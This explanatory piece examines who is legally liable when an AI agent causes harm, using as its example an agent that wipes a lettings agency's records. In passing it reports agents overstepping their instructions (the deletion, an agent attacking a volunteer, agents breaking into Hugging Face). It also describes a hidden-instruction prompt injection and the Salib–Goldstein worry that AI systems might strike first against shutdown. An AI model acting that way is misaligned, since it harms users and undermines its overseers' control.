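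### Why a company can be a legal person

Legal personhood is a set of powers and duties that lawmakers can grant wherever they find it useful. List gives the example of a university, which needs rights to own buildings, employ staff and make contracts to do its work. He calls these rights derivative because they rest on what the university does for people. He argues that AI systems could also have derivative rights if granting them promoted the interests of humans and other beings who matter for their own sake. In 2021 he suspected that it did not, at least while AI systems had only limited autonomy.

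The arrangement works for companies largely because they have people and money behind them. A company has assets that a court can seize, and directors who can decide whether to settle a claim and can be punished for their own wrongdoing. A claimant knows where to send legal papers. Courts look to a company's staff to establish what the company knew or intended. Gervais and Nay cite a 1909 American case against a railway company as authority for convicting corporations in this way.

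A language model has none of this by default. If Parliament made the storage company's agent a legal person, the lettings agency could name it in a claim, but the agent would own nothing, and somebody would still have to decide how to respond to the claim.

An AI system might acquire some of these features by running a company. Gervais and Nay say that the laws of several US states already let AI systems operate limited liability companies without continuous human oversight. The company is the legal person, and the AI system makes the company's decisions. Brensing (2026), who argues for AI personhood as a basis for cooperation between humans and machines, says that a pilot using EU limited companies is under development.

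### Electronic persons and their critics

The best-known official proposal came from the European Parliament. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, described in *Tool or Colleague?*, Parliament asked whether the autonomy of robots called for a new legal category. It asked the European Commission to consider options including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

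Supporters said that the status would merely put robots on a par with companies. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom List quotes, objected that manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines. List answers that personhood for AI would absolve the humans no more than corporate personhood absolves directors. This is a fair answer about blame but a less reassuring one about money, since one of the main reasons to form a company is to protect its owners from its debts.

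In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the European Parliament's 2017 proposal to give robots legal personality. They said that the proposal overestimated what robots could do and that no existing model of personhood fitted. They argued that treating a robot like a natural person would give it human rights, while the model of a company or a trust requires humans to direct it. The Commission never took up the proposal, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality. Gervais and Nay discuss Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger's argument that the proposal failed because it never made clear which rights and duties the status would carry.

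In July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, published a discussion paper on AI and the law. The paper raised legal personality for some AI systems as a possible, if radical, way to address gaps in liability, but did not recommend it.

In the US, Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. These laws do little to settle who pays for a harm. They also may not stop an AI system from running a company, because the legal person is the company, not the AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 sought to bar AI systems from serving as company directors or managers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) expects pressure to recognize AI personhood to come through the courts as well, because American law develops by analogy and the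 rights of corporations are an obvious starting point.

Some arguments for AI rights concern safety more than compensation. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), consider future AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. If humans can switch such a system off at will, and it can gain by striking first, each side has a reason to attack even though both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein would let these systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them, so that continued trade is worth more to both sides than conflict.

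A court could also take property from an AI system that owned some. But the argument depends on AI systems having stable goals that property helps them achieve, so it doesn't apply to a database agent whose only goal is the one an employee has just typed in.

### Attribution without personhood

Gervais and Nay think personhood is the wrong tool. They separate status, attribution and governance, which arguments about personhood tend to conflate. Status concerns which entities are persons with rights. Attribution is the step courts already take in cases like *Quoine*, and a court can attribute an AI system's conduct to a company without giving the system any status. Governance covers ways of managing risk and compensating victims, such as regulation and insurance.

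Gervais and Nay give three reasons why treating a system's conduct as intentional would not, in effect, make it a person. The attribution applies to one legal doctrine at a time, so conduct could count as intentional in tort law but not in criminal law. The human or company behind the system remains responsible, and the system gains no rights.

They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

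| Factor | When the case is stronger | In the record-deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system's actions go well beyond its instructions | Strong: the employee asked only for duplicates to go |
| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps going | Weak, unless it had got round a refusal |
| Inducement of reliance | Its design invites trust or emotional attachment | Weak |
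| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted | Probably strong |
| Deployment context | The setting is high-risk or the users are vulnerable | Moderate |

Calling a harm intentional can matter a lot, because intentional wrongs in tort can bring broader liability, fewer defences and punitive damages. These consequences are also a reason to use the label cautiously. If the agent goes far beyond its instructions, the first factor favours calling the deletion intentional, but the same fact suggests that no human at the storage company intended it. Punitive damages would then punish the company for a purpose that nobody there had. Attributing intent to the agent is safer when it only determines who has to compensate the victim.

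The five factors are a proposal, and the law firm Jones Walker notes in a summary on Mondaq that no court has to apply them. The idea behind them has more support. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. In October 2025 California enacted a law that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

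### Dogs, wolves and owners

The law has long dealt with animals, which pursue goals but cannot be blamed. Gervais and Nay point out that it assigns the risk to owners and keepers, regardless of what the animal intended. In American law, someone who keeps a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, as is someone who keeps a tame animal they know is abnormally dangerous. Gervais and Nay think this approach suits AI even better, because people design AI systems in a way that nobody designs a dog's aims.

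Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have built a framework on the comparison, drawing on medieval English law. It sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how far they answer to a responsible party. The examples are from the Harvard Gazette.

| | Domesticated | Not domesticated |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a discount that the airline did not want to honour | Fox: the OpenClaw agent that attacked a volunteer |
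| More dangerous | Pit bull: military AI | Wolf: an agent with no clear owner that empties people's crypto wallets |

Different rules could then apply to each kind. A bank's website could block any agent without Weinstock's digital dog tag, or "collar", and a shop could let agents browse but not buy.

The idea of domestication conflates whether anyone controls an agent with whether anyone can be sued for what it does. The "fox" had an operator whom nobody could find at first. Harvard Magazine presents the OpenAI agents that broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026 as a version of the wolf scenario, but there was no doubt that they were OpenAI's. They were more like pit bulls that had got loose, and losing control of a dangerous dog is a reason to hold its owner liable.

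Weinstock expects true "wolves" to appear when agents delegate through so many layers that nobody can trace the harm to a person. He also worries about "strays", agents that somebody started long ago and forgot. A stray once had an owner, who chose to leave it running. A "collar", which identifies an agent's owner, would help in both cases, but a malicious operator has good reason to leave it off.

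Weinstock suggests something like incorporation for agents that nobody can trace, so that they can appear in court. He hopes that they will "self-domesticate", as wolves are said to have done when they were fed for behaving well at the edge of the village. But an agent that can already steal money would need some reason to accept a status that lets people sue it.

### A defendant that cannot pay

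Even an AI defendant willing to pay for the harm it causes may have too little money to do so. Suppose an AI entity holds $10 million and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 million loss. The expected loss is $2 million a year, but the entity can pay at most $10 million, so its expected payment is only $100,000 a year.

Now suppose that a system of human approvals would remove the risk for $1 million a year. The system is well worth having because it prevents $2 million of expected loss. But it would save the entity only $100,000, so an entity that cares only about its own costs would turn it down, along with any other precaution costing more than $100,000. If the accident happens, the victims are left with $190 million in uncompensated losses.

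A rich owner can exploit this. A company with $1 billion could run a hundred such agents as separate entities with $10 million each. If the entities cannot be made to pay one another's debts, the victims of a single accident still get only $10 million, although the group has enough to pay them in full. Across the group, expected losses are $200 million a year and expected payments are $10 million.

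There are several ways to make the entity, or someone behind it, face more of the loss:

| Rule | Most that victims can recover | Expected annual cost to those who run the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Minimum capital of $50 million | $50 million | $500,000 |
| Compulsory insurance for the full loss | $200 million | At least $2 million, through the premium |
| A solvent owner is liable as well | $200 million | $2 million |

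A minimum capital requirement helps, but $50 million would still not make the $1 million precaution worth buying. Covering the whole loss would mean holding another $190 million. If tying up money costs 5% a year, holding that much would cost $9.5 million a year to guard against an expected loss of $2 million.

Insurance is cheaper because insurers pool risks, and List suggests it, as do Gervais and Nay. But it encourages precautions only if the insurer can check them and lower the premium in return. If the premium stays the same, the entity again has no reason to spend the $1 million. Pooling also works badly when everyone runs the same model. Premiums from a hundred such entities might bring in $200 million a year, while a flaw that struck all of them at once would cost $20 billion. A compensation fund, which Weinstock mentions, as do Gervais and Nay, would face the same difficulty unless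 a government backed it.

The last option is to make the owner pay for harms the entity is liable for. Courts rarely do this with ordinary companies, so legislators would probably have to require it. List suggests strict liability for the owners or operators of AI systems that are not responsible agents themselves, which would give those owners and operators a reason to buy insurance even if the law did not require it. But if the owner must pay anyway, the victim could have sued the owner directly, and making the AI system a legal person has achieved very little.

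Personhood serves a distinct purpose only when an AI agent has no owner. Such an agent will not buy insurance out of concern for its victims, so insurance would have to be a condition of getting something else it needs. A bank that turns away agents without a collar could also turn away those without proof of insurance.

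## How negligence and product liability law reach developers and deployers

Because nobody can sue the AI agent, the lettings agency has to claim against a person or a company. It would start with the storage company, because the two have a contract. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, 2026), treats contract as the main way to allocate losses within an AI supply chain. If the storage company promised to keep the files safe, the agency need only show that the company broke that promise.

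But the contract may cap what the storage company has to pay, and the agency has no contract with the software firm or the model developer. It needs a claim against those two in tort, the branch of law that deals with wrongs outside contract. Its main options are negligence, which requires a lack of care, and product liability, which requires a defective product.

### Who owes the agency a duty

In a negligence claim, the agency must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss. American courts require much the same elements, and Lawfare notes that the claimant must show each is more than 50% likely to be true.

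The storage company's duty is the easiest to establish, because the company took charge of the agency's records. Using AI does not change this. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce thinks a radiologist owes a patient the same duty whether she reads a scan with software or by eye.

The software developer is further from the victim. The taskforce says that the developer of a narrow tool may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would be hard for users to detect, and would cause harm. A developer is also more likely to have taken on a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. Although this seems to reward firms that never issue updates, A&O Shearman replies that failing to update could itself be a breach and makes an accident more likely.

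The taskforce thinks a model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that it may be hard to show that any particular one was foreseeable. A&O Shearman calls the application builder part of a "squeezed middle", because its customers may hold it liable for losses that it cannot pass back to the model developer.

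Negligence law protects people's bodies and belongings more readily than their finances. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that a claim for economic loss requires a special relationship, in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other. Losing three years of tenancy files probably counts as economic loss, because nothing physical is broken. The software firm has never heard of the lettings agency, so this claim could fail even if the firm was careless. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool would not have to show a special relationship.

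### What counts as carelessness

The standard is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. Courts will look at industry guidance, expert evidence and how the defendant chose and tested the model. They may also ask whether it was reasonable to use AI at all.

Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that, for a system that learned its behaviour, the taskforce expects courts to examine the training data and the tests of the system's outputs. The claim may not succeed if a reasonable programmer would have found the way the system failed difficult to predict.

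American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wiping a customer's records, and a wipe costs $400,000. Then P × L is $400 a year. Removing the login's permission to delete might take an engineer an hour, so leaving it in place would be careless. Having someone check every action by hand would cost far more than $400, so omitting that check would probably not be careless.

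A negligence claim requires carelessness by a person or a company. If the employee worded her request carelessly, the storage company is responsible for her carelessness, because employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work. The company cannot be vicariously liable for the AI agent, because only a legal person can commit a tort.

Some critics think this exposes developers to too little liability. An essay in Noema argues that American developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. That is probably too strong, because a court can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for not supplying radios, even though most of their competitors did not supply them either. But the claimant has to persuade the court that the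 unusual precaution was reasonable, which is expensive when the defendant has the technical knowledge. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the law for companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build.

### Proving what caused the deletion

Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's breach. Giving the login the power to delete clearly meets this test, whatever happened inside the model. It is much harder to show that better testing by the software firm would have prevented the deletion, because that depends on how a better-tested agent would have behaved. The agency is therefore better off relying on breaches it can prove without explaining the model.

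Where it cannot avoid the question, the taskforce suggests experiments. Suppose an expert repeats the employee's request 1,000 times on a copy of the database. The agent as sold wipes the wrong account in 12 runs, and a version with the fix the firm should have made does so in 3. If the fix creates no new failures, it would have prevented 9 of every 12 deletions (75%), so the missing fix more likely than not caused this one. If the fixed version still failed in 8 runs, the figure would be 4 of every 12 (33%), and the agency would fail the ordinary test.

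English courts have ways of helping a claimant who cannot get this far:

- If the defendant's own breach made the facts hard to prove, the court can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere cites *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010). A software firm that should have recorded the agent's inputs and did not would find it harder to benefit from the gap.
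- In *Fairchild* (2002), the limits of medical science made it impossible to prove which exposure to asbestos had caused a disease. The court held that it was enough for a breach to have materially increased the risk.
- If several careless parties together caused a single harm, it may be enough that each contributed materially. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce added this to its final statement. It could help if three companies' agents each played a part in a deletion.

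The taskforce is confident that these methods can handle opaque systems. That confidence is more justified for injuries than for lost files, because courts have not applied the *Fairchild* approach outside personal injury.

### What logs can supply

A good log of the deletion would record the employee's request, the agent's standing instructions, the model version, the records the agent read, each command it issued, the login it used and any approval. This would prove that the agent deleted the account using a login that permitted deletion, and that nobody had approved the step. It would not show why the model took the account for a duplicate. An expert could also use the log to set up the experiment, if the same model version is still available.

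Ordinary logs are weaker evidence than they look, because engineers build them for debugging. Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita* that such logs do not establish who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in, or whether any are missing. They report that on one benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, the best methods that use a language model to judge the log picked the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

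The Audita system has every agent sign its messages and cite the messages it acted on. It then reruns the incident without a suspected cause to see whether the harm still occurs. Its reports follow the elements of negligence, so they can record that a party broke a rule but that the harm would have happened anyway.

Audita's guarantees rest on demanding assumptions. An exact rerun requires fixed weights and software that always gives the same output for the same input. If another company hosts the model, a rerun gives only statistical evidence. Audita also cannot detect influence outside the recorded channel.

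### Foreseeable harm, misuse and autonomous action

A defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if the way it happened was unforeseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, the lettings agency need only show that an agent told to remove duplicates might well remove the wrong records.

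Foreseeability is also central to the taskforce's distinction between misuse and autonomous action. Suppose a fraudster had stolen the employee's password and ordered the agent to wipe the account. The taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for such misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the defendant could and should have prevented it. In its analogy, a knife manufacturer knows that some customers will stab people, but the criminal's independent decision usually breaks the chain of causation. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for liability.

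If the system acts autonomously, the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. It compares the system to a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain of causation. For example, someone who hands matches to a small child is liable for the resulting fire. The draft statement considered whether an AI system learning new behaviour might count as an intervening event, as a freak storm can. HSF Kramer reports that the taskforce expected courts to be slow to accept this, partly because policy favours holding some legal person liable.

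A&O Shearman doubts the knife analogy because misusing an AI model could do far more widespread damage. It also cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty over a ship it sold for scrap, knowing it would probably go to dangerous yards in Bangladesh. But A&O Shearman expects few such claims to succeed, because English courts dislike duties owed to an indefinite class of people.

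Some cases fall between misuse and autonomous action. For example, a fraudster might hide an instruction in a customer's file, which an agent then reads and obeys. The fraudster started the harm, but it also depended on the agent following instructions it found in a document. The taskforce's exception for preventable misuse probably matters most in these cases, because a deployer can limit what an agent may do after reading text from an untrusted source.

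Pinsent Masons concludes from the statement that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But A&O Shearman notes that the taskforce acknowledges courts may struggle to impose liability on AI providers at higher levels of autonomy without developing the law. These views can both be true, because a developer may be unable to argue that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation, but the claimant must still identify a careless human act that started the chain.

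### Design defects and failures to warn

In principle, product liability removes the need to find that careless act. In the United States, commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from foreseeable uses of products that are defective in design, manufacture or accompanying information (Institute for Law & AI, *Insuring emerging risks*, 2025).

An item has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its design, as a cracked bottle does. This is rarely relevant to software because copies are identical. A design defect affects every copy, and courts often ask whether a safer alternative was feasible. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a claimant might call an agent defective because it did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. This claim fits the record-deletion case well because the software firm could easily have built in that step. A failure-to-warn claim would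 fit if the firm knew that its agent sometimes treated whole accounts as duplicates but the firm did not tell the storage company.

In practice, a court that weighs a design against its alternatives applies a test close to negligence. Product liability still helps the claimant because the court judges the product, so what the engineers knew matters less. But American product liability generally does not cover purely financial loss, so the lettings agency would again struggle to recover its losses.

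All this assumes that software is a product. Fathom's *Do AI developers have a duty* notes that negligence generally governs claims about intangible services, and that many courts have recently applied it to claims arising from apps and algorithms. The argument for calling an AI system a product is that a company designs it once and sells it to a mass market that cannot inspect it, while the argument against is that much of what it delivers is words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a US appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The court suggested that software might be different if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

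The leading American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging among other things that the app was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings.

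In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Google remained a defendant partly on the theory that it had supplied a component.

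The ruling decided whether the claims could go ahead, so it assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, and they were never tested at trial. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that all the defendants had agreed to settle. The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). So no appeal court has reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it. Plaintiffs still use the theory. Frankfurt Kurnit describes a suit in which Florida's attorney general alleges that ChatGPT is addictive and unreliable without meaningful safeguards.

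### When a chatbot misinforms a customer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a simple negligence claim succeeded against a deployer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction afterwards. Another page of the website said he could not, and Air Canada refused to pay.

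British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies. The airline argued that Moffatt could have checked the other page, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should trust one part of the site over another. It held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

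The decision came from a small-claims body and is not binding in England. The taskforce reaches a similar position for chatbots that a business presents as communicating with its authority. However, a business may avoid liability if it labels the answers as AI-generated and disclaims any review of them. The taskforce also thinks that the developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as the maker of the statement. Slaughter and May, another law firm, notes that the taskforce focuses on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment rather than on the false statement itself. On that approach, a court would ask why Air Canada's chatbot could contradict the airline's policy page.

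### Software as a product in Britain and the EU

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it probably does not cover an AI system supplied purely as software. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* gives a CD-ROM as an example of a tangible product that would bring software within the Act. So strict liability may depend on whether the customer bought the program on a disc or downloaded it. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act, including its treatment of "pure software".

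The EU has removed this distinction. Under its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), software is a product whether it stands alone or forms part of a device. The manufacturer is liable if a defect causes damage, however careful it was. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release, so the maker of Matthias's self-adjusting lift could not disclaim responsibility for what the lift learned later.

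The directive mainly applies to developers. It covers the makers of finished products and of components, which could include the company that trained the model. It doesn't normally cover a deployer such as the storage company. But anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

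Opacity is less of an obstacle under the directive than in an ordinary negligence claim, because a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an accessible and understandable form (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026), so a developer could not comply by handing over a huge volume of raw logs.

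Courts must also presume certain things unless the manufacturer proves otherwise:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that risk | The product was defective |
| It obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
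| It was defective, and the damage is typical of the defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. What the manufacturer itself knew doesn't matter. That agents sometimes delete the wrong things is already well known in the industry, so the defence would probably help only with a new kind of failure, even though nobody fully understands these systems. Member states can restrict the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

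These rules do not help the lettings agency, because companies cannot claim under the directive. Individuals can now recover for destroyed or corrupted data, unless the data was used for professional purposes. A family could therefore claim if the same agent had wiped its photographs.

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August 2026. Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven others had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Delay matters because a claimant generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against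 a private company.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue people who were at fault, including deployers. It covered fault-based claims for damage caused by an AI system's output, or by its failure to produce one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive executive summary*. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced plans to withdraw it in February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement on the text between the Parliament and the member states. Negligence claims against deployers therefore still depend on each country's law.

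### Dividing a $1 million loss

More than one party may be liable for the same harm. Suppose an AI system causes a $1 million loss to a victim who did nothing wrong, and a court puts 50% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the deployer and 20% on the user, a separate business. The deployer is insolvent and can pay nothing.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The victim collects $500,000 from the developer and $200,000 from the user, but loses the insolvent deployer's $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $1 million from either solvent defendant, which can then seek contribution from the others. Local rules determine how the solvent defendants bear the deployer's unpaid $300,000.

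| Rule | Developer bears | User bears | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several: the developer pays first and recovers only the user's share | $800,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several: the user pays first and recovers only the developer's share | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several: the two split the missing share 5 to 2 | $714,286 | $285,714 | $0 |

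The last row follows their relative fault: the developer takes five-sevenths of the $300,000, or $214,286, and the user takes $85,714.

Joint and several liability can make a minor defendant pay more than its share. In the third row, a user with 20% of the fault bears half the loss. But several liability leaves an innocent victim without the share owed by an insolvent company, which the victim may never have heard of. It also gives a developer less reason to care whether its customers could pay for an accident.

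In England, defendants who are liable for the same damage are each liable for all of it, and can seek contributions from one another under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The EU directive also makes manufacturers jointly and severally liable. The rules vary widely among American states. In Texas, for example, a defendant is generally liable for the whole loss only if its share of responsibility exceeds 50%, so this developer, at exactly 50%, would owe $500,000.

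### When the claimant is partly at fault

The lettings agency kept no copies of its files, so a court might find it partly at fault for its loss. An English court would then reduce the damages by an amount it thought just, based on how much the agency was at fault and how far that fault contributed to the loss. The taskforce expects such reductions mainly in commercial settings, for example where a user ignores the instructions or fails to step in when errors first appear. But it stresses that a claimant's negligence "can reduce but not extinguish liability for harm", as quoted by Pinsent Masons.

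Many American states do extinguish it past a set point. States with pure comparative fault, such as California, reduce the damages by the claimant's percentage share and stop there. Georgia bars a claimant whose share is 50% or more, and Texas bars one whose share is more than 50%. For a $1 million loss, and defendants who can pay, the claimant would recover:

| Claimant's share of fault | Pure comparative fault | Barred at 50% or more | Barred above 50% |
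|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| 49% | $510,000 | $510,000 | $510,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| 51% | $490,000 | $0 | $0 |

A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, keep an older rule under which almost any fault by the claimant defeats a negligence claim.

Because of the cut-off, a claimant in Texas loses $500,000 if it is found 51% at fault rather than 50%. No log or experiment can measure fault to within one percentage point, so in a close case the whole claim may depend on a jury's rough impression of how careless it was to keep no copies.

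## What changes when a company points to its safeguards

Once the lettings agency has proved that the agent deleted its files, the storage company and its suppliers have four replies left: they had safeguards, a user bypassed them, the system acted on its own, or a customer agreed to bear the risk. Each is a different legal claim and leaves the loss with a different party, though people often treat them as the same.

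### "We had safeguards"

Pointing to safeguards helps a company most in a negligence claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) sets out the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". A software firm that tested its agent on messy databases and built in an approval step has evidence that it took ordinary care. But safeguards are no defense to a claim that does not depend on care, such as the agency's contract claim against the storage company.

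A safeguard is also evidence that the company knew about the risk. A company that points to its rule against deleting customer records without approval can hardly argue that the deletion was unforeseeable, because it must have considered that an agent might do this when it wrote the rule. The dispute is then about whether the rule was good enough, which is harder for the storage company to defend because its rule was only advisory.

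Thinking about safety can count against a company, but ignorance rarely leaves it better off, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have known. Test results raise a more serious problem, because a firm that expects them to be used against it may decide to test less. If the software firm's own tests showed 12 wipes in every 1,000 runs and it released the agent unchanged, those tests may be the best evidence against it.

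Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars claimants from proving negligence by citing precautions a company took after an accident, so that companies are not afraid to fix things. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule does not cover strict product liability. If the software firm adds an approval step after the deletion, a claimant could use that step to argue that the original design was defective, but not that the firm was negligent. The rule does not cover tests the firm ran before the deletion.

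A false claim about safeguards can also be a wrong in itself. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, and state attorneys general can act against companies that overstate how safe or accurate their AI is. Florida's attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable.

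### How much protection is enough

Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so under the Learned Hand formula a court should compare a safeguard's cost with the reduction in the expected loss. For example, a $2 million safeguard that cuts the chance of a $50 million loss from 10% to 2% reduces the expected loss by $4 million, which is more than the safeguard costs.

| | Chance of the loss | Expected loss |
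|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 10% | $5 million |
| With the safeguard | 2% | $1 million |

The safeguard costs $2 million and reduces the expected loss by $4 million, so omitting it is negligent. The formula includes the full $50 million loss, even if most of it would fall on strangers.

Now suppose the company buys the safeguard and the loss happens anyway, as it will 2% of the time. The accident does not by itself show carelessness, so the victims may have to bear the $50 million loss. Their best response is to find another safeguard the company should have had. If a further measure would have cut the chance of loss from 2% to 1%, it would have saved $500,000 on average. Omitting it was negligent if it would have cost $300,000 but not if it would have cost $700,000, regardless of the $2 million the company had already spent.

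The result also depends on how well the safeguard works. A $2 million safeguard has to cut the chance of a $50 million loss by at least 4 percentage points to pay for itself. If it only cut the chance from 10% to 7%, it would reduce the expected loss by $1.5 million, less than its cost, and a company could reasonably leave it out. Before an accident, the only estimate of how much it reduces the risk may come from the developer's own tests.

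Adding up safeguards can mislead for the same reason. Suppose the company considers a second measure that would also stop four in five accidents if used alone. If the two fail independently, the chance of an accident falls from 2% to 0.4%, which saves $800,000. If the second measure is another written instruction to the same model and fails whenever the first does, the chance stays at 2% and the second measure saves nothing. PocketOS had two safeguards of this kind.

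The formula is least helpful for harms that have never happened. If the starting chance were 0.1% instead of 10%, the same proportional cut would save only $40,000 in expected harm, and a $2 million safeguard would look excessive. When experts disagree by a factor of 100 about the probability, a court can apply the formula correctly and still have little idea whether the company was careless.

### Voluntary promises

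Courts rarely have all these numbers, so they also look at what other companies do and what the defendant has said it will do. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable (*'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

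So nobody can sue a company simply for breaking the accord. But someone suing for negligence could use it as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable. A company that has promised to hire an outside auditor will struggle to argue that outside audits are impractical. The accord is weaker evidence against a small firm that never signed, because what suits OpenAI may be impractical for a company with twenty employees. Keeping to the accord wouldn't prove that a signatory was careful either, because a court can find a whole industry careless, as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

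The accord is of limited value to victims because they must show that a broken promise caused their harm. If an agent wiped a customer's account, the lack of a board committee will seldom be the cause, but the lack of a control on what the agent could delete might be the whole cause. More specific promises are therefore more useful to claimants, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

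Existing California law requires large frontier developers, those that build the most advanced models, to write, follow and publish a framework for handling certain high-risk situations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A claimant can compare the developer's conduct with that framework. American courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence rather than as the legal standard, partly because companies would otherwise have an incentive to set low standards for themselves.

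### Whether an audit gives a defence

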